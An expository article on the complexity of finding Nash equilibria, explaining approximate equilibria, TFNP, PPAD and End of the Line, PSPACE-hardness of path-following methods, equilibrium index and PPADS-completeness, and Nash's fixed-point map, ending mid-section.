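# The complexity of computing Nash equilibria: PPAD-completeness and the Brouwer fixed-point argument

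## What is a computer asked for when it is asked for a Nash equilibrium?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several parties each choose an action and the outcome for each depends on all their choices. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a way of playing for each player such that no player could do better by changing its own play while the others keep to theirs. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, but his proof gives no practical method for finding one. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time a computer needs to solve them, lets us ask precisely whether some algorithm finds an equilibrium quickly in every game.

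A computer can quickly find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because the problem amounts to linear programming, which has fast algorithms. For games in general, nobody knows a fast algorithm. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) gives a reason to doubt that one exists by proving that the problem is complete for a class of problems called PPAD. A fast algorithm for equilibria would therefore give fast algorithms for every other problem in the class, including the search for approximate fixed points of the kind that Brouwer's theorem in topology guarantees. Stating this result requires a precise definition of the input and output of "find an equilibrium", and both take some care to define.

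### Games, strategies and equilibria

A game in normal form has $r$ players. Each player $p$ has a finite set $S_p$ of possible actions, called pure strategies, and picks one without seeing the others' choices. A pure strategy profile $s$ lists one pure strategy for each player, and the game assigns each player $p$ a payoff $u^p_s$ for every profile $s$. Nash assumed that the players neither communicate nor form coalitions.

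Players may randomise. A mixed strategy for player $p$ is a probability distribution over $S_p$, that is, a number $x^p_j \ge 0$ for each pure strategy $j$, with the numbers adding up to 1. The players draw independently, so the profile $s = (s_1, \dots, s_r)$ comes up with probability $x_s = x^1_{s_1} x^2_{s_2} \cdots x^r_{s_r}$, and player $p$'s expected payoff is

$$U^p(x) = \sum_{s} u^p_s \, x_s .$$

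Let $U^p_j(x)$ be player $p$'s expected payoff from playing the pure strategy $j$ while the other players keep their mixed strategies in $x$. A best response is a strategy, pure or mixed, with the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of mixed strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others.

This definition can be checked with finitely many comparisons, even though each player has infinitely many alternative strategies. The expected payoff $U^p(x)$ is an average of the payoffs $U^p_j(x)$, weighted by the probabilities $x^p_j$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. No mixed strategy therefore does better than the best pure strategy, and a mixed strategy does equally well only if it puts all its probability on pure strategies that tie for best. So a profile is an equilibrium exactly when no player puts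 positive probability on a pure strategy while another pure strategy would give that player a strictly higher expected payoff.

Nash's proof uses the same test in a different form. For a player $p$ and a pure strategy $j$, the deviation gain is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; U^p_j(x) - U^p(x)\bigr),$$

the extra expected payoff from switching to $j$, or zero if the switch does not help. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when every deviation gain is zero. From these gains Nash built a continuous map whose fixed points are the equilibria, and Brouwer's theorem then gave him his result: every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

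A player who mixes two strategies at equilibrium must be indifferent between them, so it gains nothing by getting its own probabilities right. The other players' indifference determines those probabilities. Much of what follows relies on this odd feature of mixed equilibria.

### A game with three players

Three players each choose 0 or 1. Player 1 earns 1 for matching player 2, player 2 earns 1 for matching player 3, and player 3 earns 1 for differing from player 1. A player who fails earns 0.

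| Choices of players 1, 2, 3 | Payoffs to players 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

In every row, at least one player gets 0 and could get 1 by switching strategies. So the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, and by Nash's theorem it must have a mixed one.

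Let $q_1, q_2, q_3$ be the probabilities with which the three players choose 1. Player 1's expected payoff is $q_2$ from choosing 1 and $1 - q_2$ from choosing 0. Its best response is therefore 1 if $q_2 > \tfrac12$, 0 if $q_2 < \tfrac12$, and any mix of the two if $q_2 = \tfrac12$. Player 2 responds to $q_3$ in the same way. Player 3 does the reverse with $q_1$, choosing 0 if $q_1 > \tfrac12$ and 1 if $q_1 < \tfrac12$.

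Suppose that $q_2 > \tfrac12$ at some equilibrium. Then player 1 chooses 1 for certain, so player 3 chooses 0 for certain, so player 2 chooses 0 for certain, and $q_2 = 0$, a contradiction. If $q_2 < \tfrac12$, the same argument gives $q_2 = 1$, also a contradiction, so $q_2 = \tfrac12$. Player 2 mixes only if it is indifferent, which requires $q_3 = \tfrac12$, and player 3 mixes only if $q_1 = \tfrac12$. When all three probabilities are $\tfrac12$, no player can gain by deviating, so this is the only equilibrium. Each player's expected payoff is one half.

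This is Jordan's game with player 2's two labels swapped. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) presents Jordan's game with the three players arranged in a cycle, each trying to differ from the next. Hart and Mas-Colell used the game in their study of learning rules under which each player knows only its own payoffs. As Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) recount in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, they showed that no deterministic, stationary rule of that kind in continuous time reaches equilibrium in every game, even when the equilibrium is unique. That result concerns what players can learn with limited information. A computer given the whole payoff table solves this game at once.

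### The length of the input

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on an input of $n$ bits, it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of $n$ steps. This is the usual formal stand-in for "fast". If an algorithm takes $n^3$ steps, doubling the length of the input multiplies the number of steps by eight; if it takes $2^n$ steps, a single extra bit doubles the number. Because running time is measured against the length of the input, a claim that equilibria are easy or hard to find depends on how one writes the game down.

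The obvious way to describe a game to a computer is with a payoff table. With $r$ players and $n$ strategies each, the table lists $r$ payoffs for each of the $n^r$ strategy profiles, so it has $r \times n^r$ entries. The three-player game above needs $3 \times 2^3 = 24$. Two players with a hundred strategies each need 20,000, which a computer can easily handle, but a hundred players with two strategies each need more than $10^{32}$, too many to ever write down. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the table could therefore take time exponential in the number of players and still count as fast.

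For this reason, a statement about "$n$-player games" is ambiguous until its author says whether the number of players is fixed. If it is, the table grows only as a fixed power of the number of strategies, so polynomial time means polynomial in the number of strategies. Daskalakis and colleagues define a separate problem, $r$-Nash, for each fixed number of players $r$. If the number of players can grow, the game needs a shorter description, as in graphical games, where each payoff depends only on a few neighbours. In the three-player example, every payoff depends on two choices, so the game needs four numbers per player, or twelve in all. A ring of a hundred such players needs 400 numbers instead of about $10^{32}$.

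### Why the computer returns an approximation

With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities may be irrational even when every payoff is a whole number, so they cannot always be written exactly in finitely many digits. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, compares this to finding a root of a polynomial $f$ of odd degree. A root exists but may be irrational, so one settles for a number $x$ at which $|f(x)|$ is smaller than some tolerance. For games, the tolerance is an amount of payoff, ε, and the computer must return a strategy profile in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy.

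The tolerance is part of the input, and how it is written matters too. In $r$-Nash, the input includes an integer $A$ in binary, and the tolerance is $\varepsilon = 1/A$. An accuracy of one part in a million takes about twenty bits to specify, and each further bit halves $\varepsilon$. A polynomial-time algorithm must run in time bounded by a fixed power of $|G| + \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $|G|$ is the length of the game's description. Making the tolerance a billion times smaller adds only about thirty bits, so the algorithm can take only moderately longer. An algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ is therefore not polynomial-time, although it may be fast enough when $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is sufficient.

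A short answer always exists. Daskalakis and colleagues note that one can round an exact equilibrium so that every probability is a multiple of $\varepsilon/(2rM)$, where $M$ is the largest total of any one player's payoffs over the whole table, and still stay within the tolerance. In the three-player game each player's payoffs total 4, so for ε = 0.01 it is enough to consider multiples of 1/2400. (The fair coins need no rounding at all, of course.)

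Because ε is an amount of payoff, its meaning depends on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying all payoffs by a hundred leaves the equilibria unchanged but makes a fixed ε a hundred times stricter. Authors therefore often rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 before stating a tolerance. A small ε limits how much each player could gain by deviating, but it does not guarantee that the profile is near an exact equilibrium.

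### Two meanings of "approximate"

The definition has two natural relaxations. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is within ε of what its best response would give. In an ε-well-supported equilibrium, every pure strategy a player uses with positive probability has an expected payoff within ε of the best response's. Daskalakis and colleagues work mainly with well-supported equilibria, but their paper calls them simply "ε-Nash equilibria", which has confused readers.

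If every strategy in a mixture is within ε of the best, then their average is too, so a well-supported equilibrium is always an approximate one with the same ε. The converse fails, as the three-player game shows. Let players 1 and 3 toss fair coins while player 2 chooses 1 with probability 0.6. Players 2 and 3 are indifferent between their choices. Player 1 expects 0.6 from choosing 1 and 0.4 from choosing 0, so it averages 0.5 and could gain 0.1 by always choosing 1. The profile is therefore a 0.1-approximate equilibrium. But player 1 chooses 0 half the time, and that choice is 0.2 below the best, so the profile is well-supported only for ε of 0.2 or more.

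In an approximate equilibrium, a player can still sometimes use a strategy that is much worse than the best one available. Suppose that two players each hold a coin worth 1 and may keep it or throw it away, and that neither's choice affects the other's payoff. If each throws the coin away with probability 0.01, each loses 0.01 on average, so the profile is a 0.01-approximate equilibrium, even though throwing the coin away gives a payoff 1 lower than keeping it.

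The repair is obvious in this case: delete the foolish strategy and scale up what is left. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the repair works in general. From an ε-approximate equilibrium one can compute, in polynomial time, a well-supported equilibrium with tolerance

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\bigl(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 1 + 4(r-1)\,u_{\max}\bigr),$$

where $u_{\max}$ is the largest payoff in the table. Their argument starts from a number $k > 1$. In an ε-approximate equilibrium a player's strategies fall short of its best response by at most ε on average, so those that fall short by more than $k\varepsilon$ carry a total probability of at most $1/k$. Delete them for every player at once and rescale. The deletions change the mixtures that everyone else faces, so a strategy that survived because it was good may now be somewhat less good. The damage is limited, because each player's probabilities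 move by at most $2/(k-1)$ in total, and hence no expected payoff moves by more than $\Delta = 2(r-1)u_{\max}/(k-1)$. A surviving strategy was within $k\varepsilon$ of the best before the deletions and is within $k\varepsilon + 2\Delta$ after them. Setting $k = 1 + 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ gives the formula.

Converting an approximate equilibrium into a well-supported one increases the tolerance from ε to something on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For the three-player game the new tolerance is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 9)$, so to be sure of a 0.1-well-supported equilibrium one must start from an approximate equilibrium with ε of about 0.00012. When ε is written in binary this hardly matters, since squaring ε only doubles the number of digits. It matters a great deal when the tolerance is a large constant. At ε = 0.3 the formula gives a number above 5, in a game where no payoff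 exceeds 1. Anyone stating a result about constant tolerances therefore has to specify whether it concerns approximate or well-supported equilibria.

### Search problems and reductions

Complexity theorists treat the task as a search problem, which consists of a set of inputs and, for each input, a set of acceptable solutions. The solutions must be short relative to the input, and a computer must be able to check them in polynomial time. In $r$-Nash, the input is an $r$-player game with the integer $A$, and the solutions are the game's $1/A$-well-supported equilibria. The difficulty lies in finding a solution, since a computer can easily check one by computing the expected payoff of every pure strategy and seeing whether any strategy in use falls more than $1/A$ below that player's best.

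A reduction from a search problem X to a search problem Y is a pair of polynomial-time procedures. The first turns any input of X into an input of Y, and the second turns any solution of that Y-input back into a solution of the X-input. A fast algorithm for Y then yields a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. The repair of approximate equilibria is one such reduction. Its first procedure keeps the game but squares the allowed error, and its second deletes strategies and rescales the remaining probabilities.

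Goldberg gives an example in which the game itself changes. A symmetric game is one in which the two players have the same strategies and the same payoffs with the roles swapped. A classical reduction shows that such games are no easier to solve than two-player games in general. The reduction starts with any two-player game and adds a constant to all payoffs to make them positive, which does not affect the equilibria. In the new game, each player chooses a role, row or column, and a strategy for that role. If the two choose different roles, they receive the old game's payoffs, and if they choose the same role, both get zero.

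At an equilibrium of the new game, the players cannot both choose the same role for certain, since either would gain by switching. So at least one assignment of different roles to the two players has positive probability. Under that assignment, each player's probabilities on the strategies in its role can be rescaled to add up to 1. Every strategy still in use was a best response in the new game, so it is a best response in the original game, and the rescaled probabilities form an equilibrium of the original game.

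To show that Nash equilibria are hard to find, one has to start from a problem believed to be hard and construct, for each of its inputs, a game whose every equilibrium yields a solution. A reduction in the other direction, which turns games into instances of some other problem, shows only that equilibria are no harder to find than that problem's solutions.

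## Why is NP-completeness the wrong test, and what is PPAD?

Hardness proofs usually start from satisfiability. The input is a formula in variables that can each be true or false, such as "($a$ or $b$) and (not $a$ or $b$)". The task is to find truth values that make the whole formula true, or to report that there are none. This example is true whenever $b$ is true. A hundred variables can be given truth values in about $10^{30}$ ways, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula.

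NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability, the question of whether a formula can be made true, is in NP because a satisfying assignment is itself the proof. A problem is NP-hard if every question in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also lies in NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in NP. Few complexity theorists expect such an algorithm to exist, so a proof of NP-hardness is strong evidence that a problem has no fast solution. Such a proof is almost certainly out of reach for finding a Nash equilibrium, because Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has one.

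### Why a reduction from satisfiability would prove too much

Suppose somebody found a reduction from satisfiability to $r$-Nash. Its first procedure would turn a formula $\varphi$ into a game. Its second, the decoder, would turn any equilibrium of that game into the right answer for $\varphi$, either a satisfying assignment or the word "unsatisfiable".

If a formula $\varphi$ has no satisfying assignment, its game still has an equilibrium $x$, because every game has one. Given $x$, the decoder must output "unsatisfiable", since there is no satisfying assignment to output. Anyone given $\varphi$ and $x$ can build the game, check that $x$ is an equilibrium and run the decoder. If $\varphi$ were satisfiable, the decoder would produce a satisfying assignment from every equilibrium, including $x$. So $x$ is a short proof that $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, and it can be checked quickly.

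It would be astonishing if every unsatisfiable formula had a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short for unsatisfiable formulas. The class coNP consists of the questions in which every "no" has a short proof. Every question in NP reduces to satisfiability, so if unsatisfiability always had short proofs, every "no" in NP would have one too, and NP would equal coNP. Goldberg, who credits the argument to Nimrod Megiddo, remarks that complexity theorists consider NP = coNP almost as unlikely as fast algorithms for all of NP.

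The argument relies only on the facts that an equilibrium always exists and that a computer can check one quickly, so it applies to every search problem with both properties. It fails if either is missing. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, a shortest tour through a set of cities always exists. Finding it is NP-hard, but this doesn't contradict the argument, because nobody knows a quick way to check that a tour is the shortest. Conversely, if NP did equal coNP, some problem with both properties would be as hard as satisfiability. *Search problems, and total search problems* (2022), a set of University of Oxford lecture slides, attributes this converse to a 1991 paper by Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou.

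### Questions about equilibria that are NP-hard

Finding a Nash equilibrium with some extra property can be NP-hard, because Nash's theorem does not guarantee that such an equilibrium exists. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves several such hardness results with one construction, which turns a formula $\varphi$ with $n$ variables into a symmetric two-player game. Each player has one strategy for every literal (a variable or its negation), one for every variable, one for every clause (a group of literals joined by "or"), and one extra strategy, the fallback.

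If both players name literals, each gets a payoff of 1, unless the two literals contradict each other, in which case each gets −2. A player who names a clause against a literal gets 2 if the literal is not in the clause and $2 - n$ if it is. The same payoffs apply to a player who names a variable against a literal, with the variable's two literals in place of the clause. A player who chooses the fallback gets 0 if the other player also chooses it and 1 otherwise. In every other case, a player gets −2.

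Suppose $\varphi$ is satisfiable and both players pick uniformly among the $n$ true literals of the same satisfying assignment. Each earns 1. A player who deviates to a clause earns $2 - nq$, where $q$ is the probability that the opponent picks a literal in that clause. Every clause contains at least one true literal, so $q \ge 1/n$ and the deviation earns at most 1. If the assignment left some clause unsatisfied, $q$ would be 0, the deviation would earn 2, and the profile would not be an equilibrium. The variable strategies use the same formula to deter each player from neglecting any variable. Conitzer and Sandholm show that the game has exactly one other equilibrium, in which both players choose the fallback and earn 0.

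The game therefore has a second equilibrium exactly when $\varphi$ is satisfiable, so it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has more than one. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel had already proved this in 1989. It is also NP-hard to decide whether a player ever uses a given strategy in equilibrium, or whether some equilibrium reaches a given total payoff, even when that total is the highest that any outcome of the game offers (here 2). Counting equilibria is harder still, because it is at least as hard as counting satisfying assignments. For example, a formula with seven satisfying assignments yields a game with eight equilibria. *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (2019) lists further problems in which a solution is no longer guaranteed to exist, and cites the result that it is coNP-hard to decide whether two games have the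 same equilibria.

None of this makes it hard to find an arbitrary equilibrium. An algorithm that has to find only one equilibrium of Conitzer and Sandholm's game can always return the fallback pair, which doesn't help determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

### Total search problems and the principles behind them

Megiddo and Papadimitriou gave the name TFNP to the class of total search problems, in which every input has a solution and a computer can check solutions in polynomial time. The class contains $r$-Nash and the problem of factoring whole numbers, whose difficulty much of cryptography has relied on. The natural next step would be to prove that $r$-Nash is complete for TFNP, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in the class, but nobody has found any TFNP-complete problem.

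The reason is that the usual way of obtaining complete problems doesn't work for TFNP. For NP, we can list all possible checking programs, give each a clock that stops it after polynomially many steps, and ask whether a given program accepts some short string. Every problem in NP is a special case of this question. The same method for TFNP would need a list of the checking programs that accept at least one string for every input, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program has that property. Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument*, calls such classes "semantic" and observes that they tend not to have complete problems.

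Daskalakis and colleagues go further, writing that such classes are known to have no complete problems. Nobody has proved this for TFNP. *An Oracle with no UP-Complete Sets, but NP = PSPACE* (2024) notes that TFNP would have complete problems if NP equalled coNP, so a proof that it has none would also show that NP ≠ coNP, settling one of the central open questions of the field. In *Towards a Unified Complexity Theory of Total Functions* (2017), Goldberg and Papadimitriou write only that the class "appears not to have complete problems". *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) supports that view by arguing that every total problem rests on some mathematical principle that guarantees its solutions, and that probably no single principle would serve for all of them.

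Papadimitriou grouped total problems by the principle that proves their solutions exist, and defined a complexity class for each principle.

| Principle | Class | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| A directed graph without cycles has a node with no outgoing edge | PLS | Finding a solution that no small change improves |
| A function from a finite set to a smaller one sends two elements to the same place | PPP | Finding such a collision |
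| A graph with one node of odd degree has another | PPA | Finding a second tour through all nodes of a graph with odd degrees |
| A directed graph with one unbalanced node has another | PPAD | Finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point |

The degree of a node is its number of edges, and a node is unbalanced if more edges go out than come in, or the reverse. Each principle is easy to prove. The difficulty comes from size, because the graph or function is exponentially large and the input is only a small program or circuit that computes it piece by piece. Ghentiyala and Li (2025), in *Hierarchies Within TFNP*, point out that the standard complete problems of all the well-studied classes have this form, but that the scheme leaves gaps. For example, there is always a prime between a number and its double, but the problem of producing a large prime without randomness has long been hard to classify.

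Papadimitriou illustrates the gap between existence and search with chess players. Suppose everyone remembers every game they have played, and you have played an odd number. Each game adds one to two people's tallies, so the number of people with odd tallies is even, and somebody else must have an odd tally too. You can find such a person if all players pair up their games in order, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. You first visit your last opponent. If their tally is even, their game with you is paired with another, so you next visit their opponent in that game, and so on. The search must end at another player with an odd tally, but it may take as many visits as there have ever been games of chess.

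### End of the Line

PPAD stands for "polynomial parity argument on a directed graph". Its defining problem, End of the Line, uses the simplest case of the principle, in which every node has at most one edge coming in and at most one going out. Such a graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated nodes.

The nodes are the $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. The input describes the edges by two Boolean circuits, networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates, each of which takes an $n$-bit string and outputs another. The circuit $S$ proposes a successor for each node and $P$ proposes a predecessor. There is an edge from $x$ to $y$ when the two proposals agree, that is, when $S(x) = y$ and $P(y) = x$. The node $0^n$, the string of $n$ zeros, is the given start, and the circuits must satisfy

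$$P(0^n) = 0^n \neq S(0^n).$$

The task is to find a string $x$ such that

$$P(S(x)) \neq x \quad\text{or}\quad S(P(x)) \neq x \neq 0^n .$$

If the left-hand condition holds, going forward from $x$ and then back does not return to $x$, so $x$ has no outgoing edge and a path stops there. If the right-hand condition holds, $x$ has no incoming edge, so a path begins at $x$, and $x$ is not the given start. (If $P$ does not confirm the successor that $S$ proposes for $0^n$, then $0^n$ has no outgoing edge and is itself a solution.)

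With three bits there are eight nodes, and the circuits might describe a path 000 → 101 → 011 → 110, a cycle between 001 and 100, and a path 010 → 111. The last node of each path is its own proposed successor, and the first node is its own proposed predecessor.

| $x$ | $S(x)$ | $P(x)$ | $P(S(x))$ | $S(P(x))$ | Solution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 000 | 000 | 101 | no, the given start |
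| 101 | 011 | 000 | 101 | 101 | no |
| 011 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 011 | no |
| 110 | 110 | 011 | 011 | 110 | yes, a path stops here |
| 001 | 100 | 100 | 001 | 001 | no |
| 100 | 001 | 001 | 100 | 100 | no |
| 010 | 111 | 010 | 010 | 111 | yes, a path begins here |
| 111 | 111 | 010 | 010 | 111 | yes, a path stops here |

The valid answers are 110, 010 and 111. The existence proof follows the path from the given start, 000, to its end at 110. This path cannot return to 000, which has no incoming edge, or to any other node it has already visited, since that node would then have two incoming edges. Because there are finitely many nodes, the path must end. An algorithm may instead return 010 or 111, the two ends of the other path.

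This reasoning works for any circuits $S$ and $P$ that satisfy the condition at $0^n$, which a computer can check by evaluating each circuit once. Because every input that passes this check has a solution, we avoid the obstacle to a complete problem for TFNP, namely having to decide whether an input has a solution.

In an eight-node graph, following the path quickly leads to its end. With 100-bit strings, the graph has about $10^{30}$ nodes, although circuits with a few thousand gates may be enough to describe it. Each step along the path requires only one evaluation of $S$ and one of $P$, but the path may run through most of the nodes, and a computer taking a billion steps a second would then need about forty trillion years to follow it. Testing strings one by one is no faster when there are few ends. However, a long path does not by itself make an instance hard. If $S$ adds 1 to a binary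 number and stops at the largest, the path visits every node, but its end is clearly the string of all ones. No one knows a method that finds an end quickly for every pair of circuits, and there is evidence that none exists.

PPAD is the class of total search problems that reduce in polynomial time to End of the Line. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every problem in the class reduces to it, and it is enough to show that End of the Line does. Papadimitriou introduced the class largely to classify the problem of finding Nash equilibria. He proved that finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete, as is a problem based on Sperner's lemma, a statement about coloured triangulations that implies Brouwer's theorem. He also showed that finding a two-player equilibrium is in PPAD, but its completeness remained a conjecture. To prove that finding equilibria is PPAD-complete, Daskalakis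 and colleagues needed a way to turn any pair of circuits into a game in which every equilibrium reveals an end of a path.

### The end of one particular path

The problem becomes far harder if we ask specifically for the end of the path that starts at $0^n$, which is the only other end that must exist. In the example, 110 would then be the only correct answer. Papadimitriou proved that this version is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and coNP.

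The proof represents a computation as a path. Using a result of Charles Bennett's, we can make any machine with polynomially many memory cells reversible, so that each complete snapshot of its memory determines both the next snapshot and the previous one. Let the nodes be snapshots, let $S$ compute the next one and $P$ the previous one, and let $0^n$ represent the starting snapshot. The path from $0^n$ is then the machine's whole run, possibly exponentially long, and the snapshot at its end contains the answer. Finding the end of a different path would not help, because a snapshot in which the machine has halted with arbitrary memory contents is also the end of some path and is easy to write down, but it has nothing to do with this run.

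Checking an answer also becomes difficult. Two circuit evaluations confirm that a path stops at 111, but there is no apparent short proof that a given end belongs to the path from $0^n$. This version still has a solution for every input, but it is apparently not in TFNP, so the argument against NP-hardness no longer applies.

The distinction matters for games because several standard methods find an equilibrium by following a path. The best known is the Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games, which moves from one pair of mixed strategies to the next by a fixed rule until it reaches an equilibrium. The user starts it by choosing a pure strategy of either player, and different choices can lead to different equilibria. Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel had shown that the path can be exponentially long, but a faster method might still have found the equilibrium at its end without following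 it. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) that computing any one of the equilibria the algorithm could return is PSPACE-complete. A polynomial-time method for doing so would therefore make every problem in PSPACE solvable in polynomial time.

They proved the same for a method that economists devised in order to select one equilibrium among many. In the tracing procedure of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, the players begin with a simple game $G_0$ in which each player's prior beliefs about the others make one strategy best whatever the others do. The game then changes gradually into the real game $G$ through the mixtures

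$$G_t = (1-t)\,G_0 + t\,G,$$

and one follows the equilibrium continuously from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. For almost all games this leads to a single equilibrium of $G$. But the path need not move steadily forward, because an equilibrium can disappear as $t$ grows, and then the path continues only if $t$ decreases for a while. For paths of fixed points followed in the same manner, Goldberg and colleagues construct examples with exponentially many such reversals. Finding the equilibrium that the tracing procedure selects is PSPACE-complete even with two players. If the procedure is meant to describe how people settle on an equilibrium, this is an awkward result, since it asks more of them than finding an equilibrium of some kind.

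### Neighbouring classes and the sign of an equilibrium

Several classes are closely related to PPAD. Removing the directions from the edges gives PPA, which contains PPAD. In the middle of an undirected path, you can't tell which way leads away from the start. Accepting only the end of a path as a solution, and not another start, gives PPADS, which also contains PPAD and lies within PPP. PLS is based on improvement instead of parity. CLS, short for continuous local search, consists of the problems in both PLS and PPAD. One of its complete problems is a version of End of the Line in which a score must rise with every step along a path. Nobody has proved that any two of these classes differ, and a proof would show that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of questions a computer can answer in polynomial time.

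*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (2026) describes PPAD problems as those whose solutions exist by an efficient signed counting argument. Each node where a path ends counts as +1, and each node where a path begins counts as −1. Every path contributes one of each, so the total is zero, or +1 if the given start is left out. At least one +1 node must therefore exist. In the three-bit example, 110 and 111 count as +1 and 010 counts as −1. PPADS requires the answer to be a +1 node, while PPAD also accepts a −1 node other than the given start. This difference has a counterpart in games.

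Lloyd Shapley found in 1974 that equilibria carry signs that behave in the same way. The definition applies to two-player games that are nondegenerate, meaning that no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than the number of pure strategies it mixes. In such a game both players use the same number $k$ of pure strategies at any equilibrium. Restrict the players' payoff matrices to those strategies and call the results $A'$ and $B'$. If all payoffs are positive, the index of the equilibrium is

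$$(-1)^{k+1}\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\det A' \cdot \det B'\bigr).$$

The index is always +1 or −1, and the indices of all the equilibria of a game add up to +1.

The stag hunt is a convenient example. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 1 to whoever hunts it, while a stag is worth 8 to each hunter if both go after it and nothing to one who tries alone. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. There is a third in which each hunts the stag with probability 1/8, which makes the other indifferent. After adding 1 to every payoff to make them all positive, the matrices are

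$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B' = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both determinants are 16 and $k = 2$, so the mixed equilibrium has index −1. The two pure equilibria have index +1, as pure equilibria always do in nondegenerate games, so the three indices sum to +1.

*Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, September 2026) showed that the resemblance between signed equilibria and signed ends is exact. The proof of membership in PPADS uses the paths of the Lemke–Howson algorithm. The two ends of each path have opposite signs, and the algorithm's artificial starting point counts as −1, so if every path runs from its negative end to its positive one, the paths stop exactly at the equilibria of index +1. The hardness proof turns circuits $S$ and $P$ into a nondegenerate game in which every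 equilibrium of index +1 is one from which one can recover a node where a path stops. Earlier reductions did not suffice, because a construction that only guarantees some solution may swap signs or create new equilibria of the wrong sign. In 2019 Daskalakis had asked whether any natural problem without a circuit or program in its input is PPADS-complete. Finding an equilibrium of index +1 is such a problem, since its input is just two payoff tables.

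The problem is restricted to nondegenerate games, but deciding whether a game is nondegenerate is coNP-complete. Kontogiannis and colleagues therefore also study a version that takes any two-player game and accepts any equilibrium whose index is either +1 or not properly defined. This version is also PPADS-complete.

Game theorists had reasons to prefer equilibria of index +1 before anyone studied the complexity of finding them. An isolated equilibrium has index +1 exactly when one can make it the only equilibrium by adding strategies that are inferior replies at that equilibrium. The Lemke–Howson algorithm and the tracing procedure also generally arrive at equilibria of index +1. Finding any equilibrium of index +1 is a problem in TFNP, but finding the one at the end of a particular path is PSPACE-complete.

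## How do deviation gains turn equilibria into fixed points?

A proof that finding equilibria is in PPAD has to turn every game into an instance of End of the Line. The first step comes from Nash's existence proof, which defines, for any finite game, a continuous function whose fixed points (the points it maps to themselves) are exactly the game's equilibria.

### Brouwer's theorem

Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous function from a nonempty compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. A set in ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary, and convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

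The theorem fails without these conditions. Adding 1 to every number moves every point of the number line, which is unbounded. Halving moves every number in the interval from 0 to 1 if we leave out 0 itself. A quarter turn moves every point of a flat ring, which is not convex because of its hole.

Brouwer's theorem has a short proof in one dimension. If a continuous function $f$ maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, then $f(x) - x$ is at least 0 at the left end and at most 0 at the right end, so it equals 0 somewhere in the interval. Repeatedly halving the interval quickly approximates such a point. In higher dimensions, halving no longer works because each coordinate has its own difference $f(x)_i - x_i$, and all of them must equal 0 at the same point.

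The mixed strategy profiles of a game form a compact convex set. Each player's mixed strategies form a simplex, which is a segment if the player has two pure strategies, a triangle if there are three, and a higher-dimensional version of a triangle if there are more. A profile consists of one point from each player's simplex. In the three-player game, a profile is a triple $(q_1, q_2, q_3)$ of probabilities of choosing 1, so the set of profiles is a cube.

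### Nash's map

Take one player with $n$ pure strategies, and let $x_j$ be the probability it gives to strategy $j$. Write $U_j$ for its expected payoff from $j$ and $\bar U$ for its expected payoff from the whole mixture, both against the other players' current strategies. The deviation gain of $j$ is $g_j = \max(0, U_j - \bar U)$, and $G$ is the sum of the player's $n$ gains. Nash's map replaces $x_j$ by

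$$y_j = \frac{x_j + g_j}{1 + G},$$

and does the same for every other player at the same time, using the old profile throughout.

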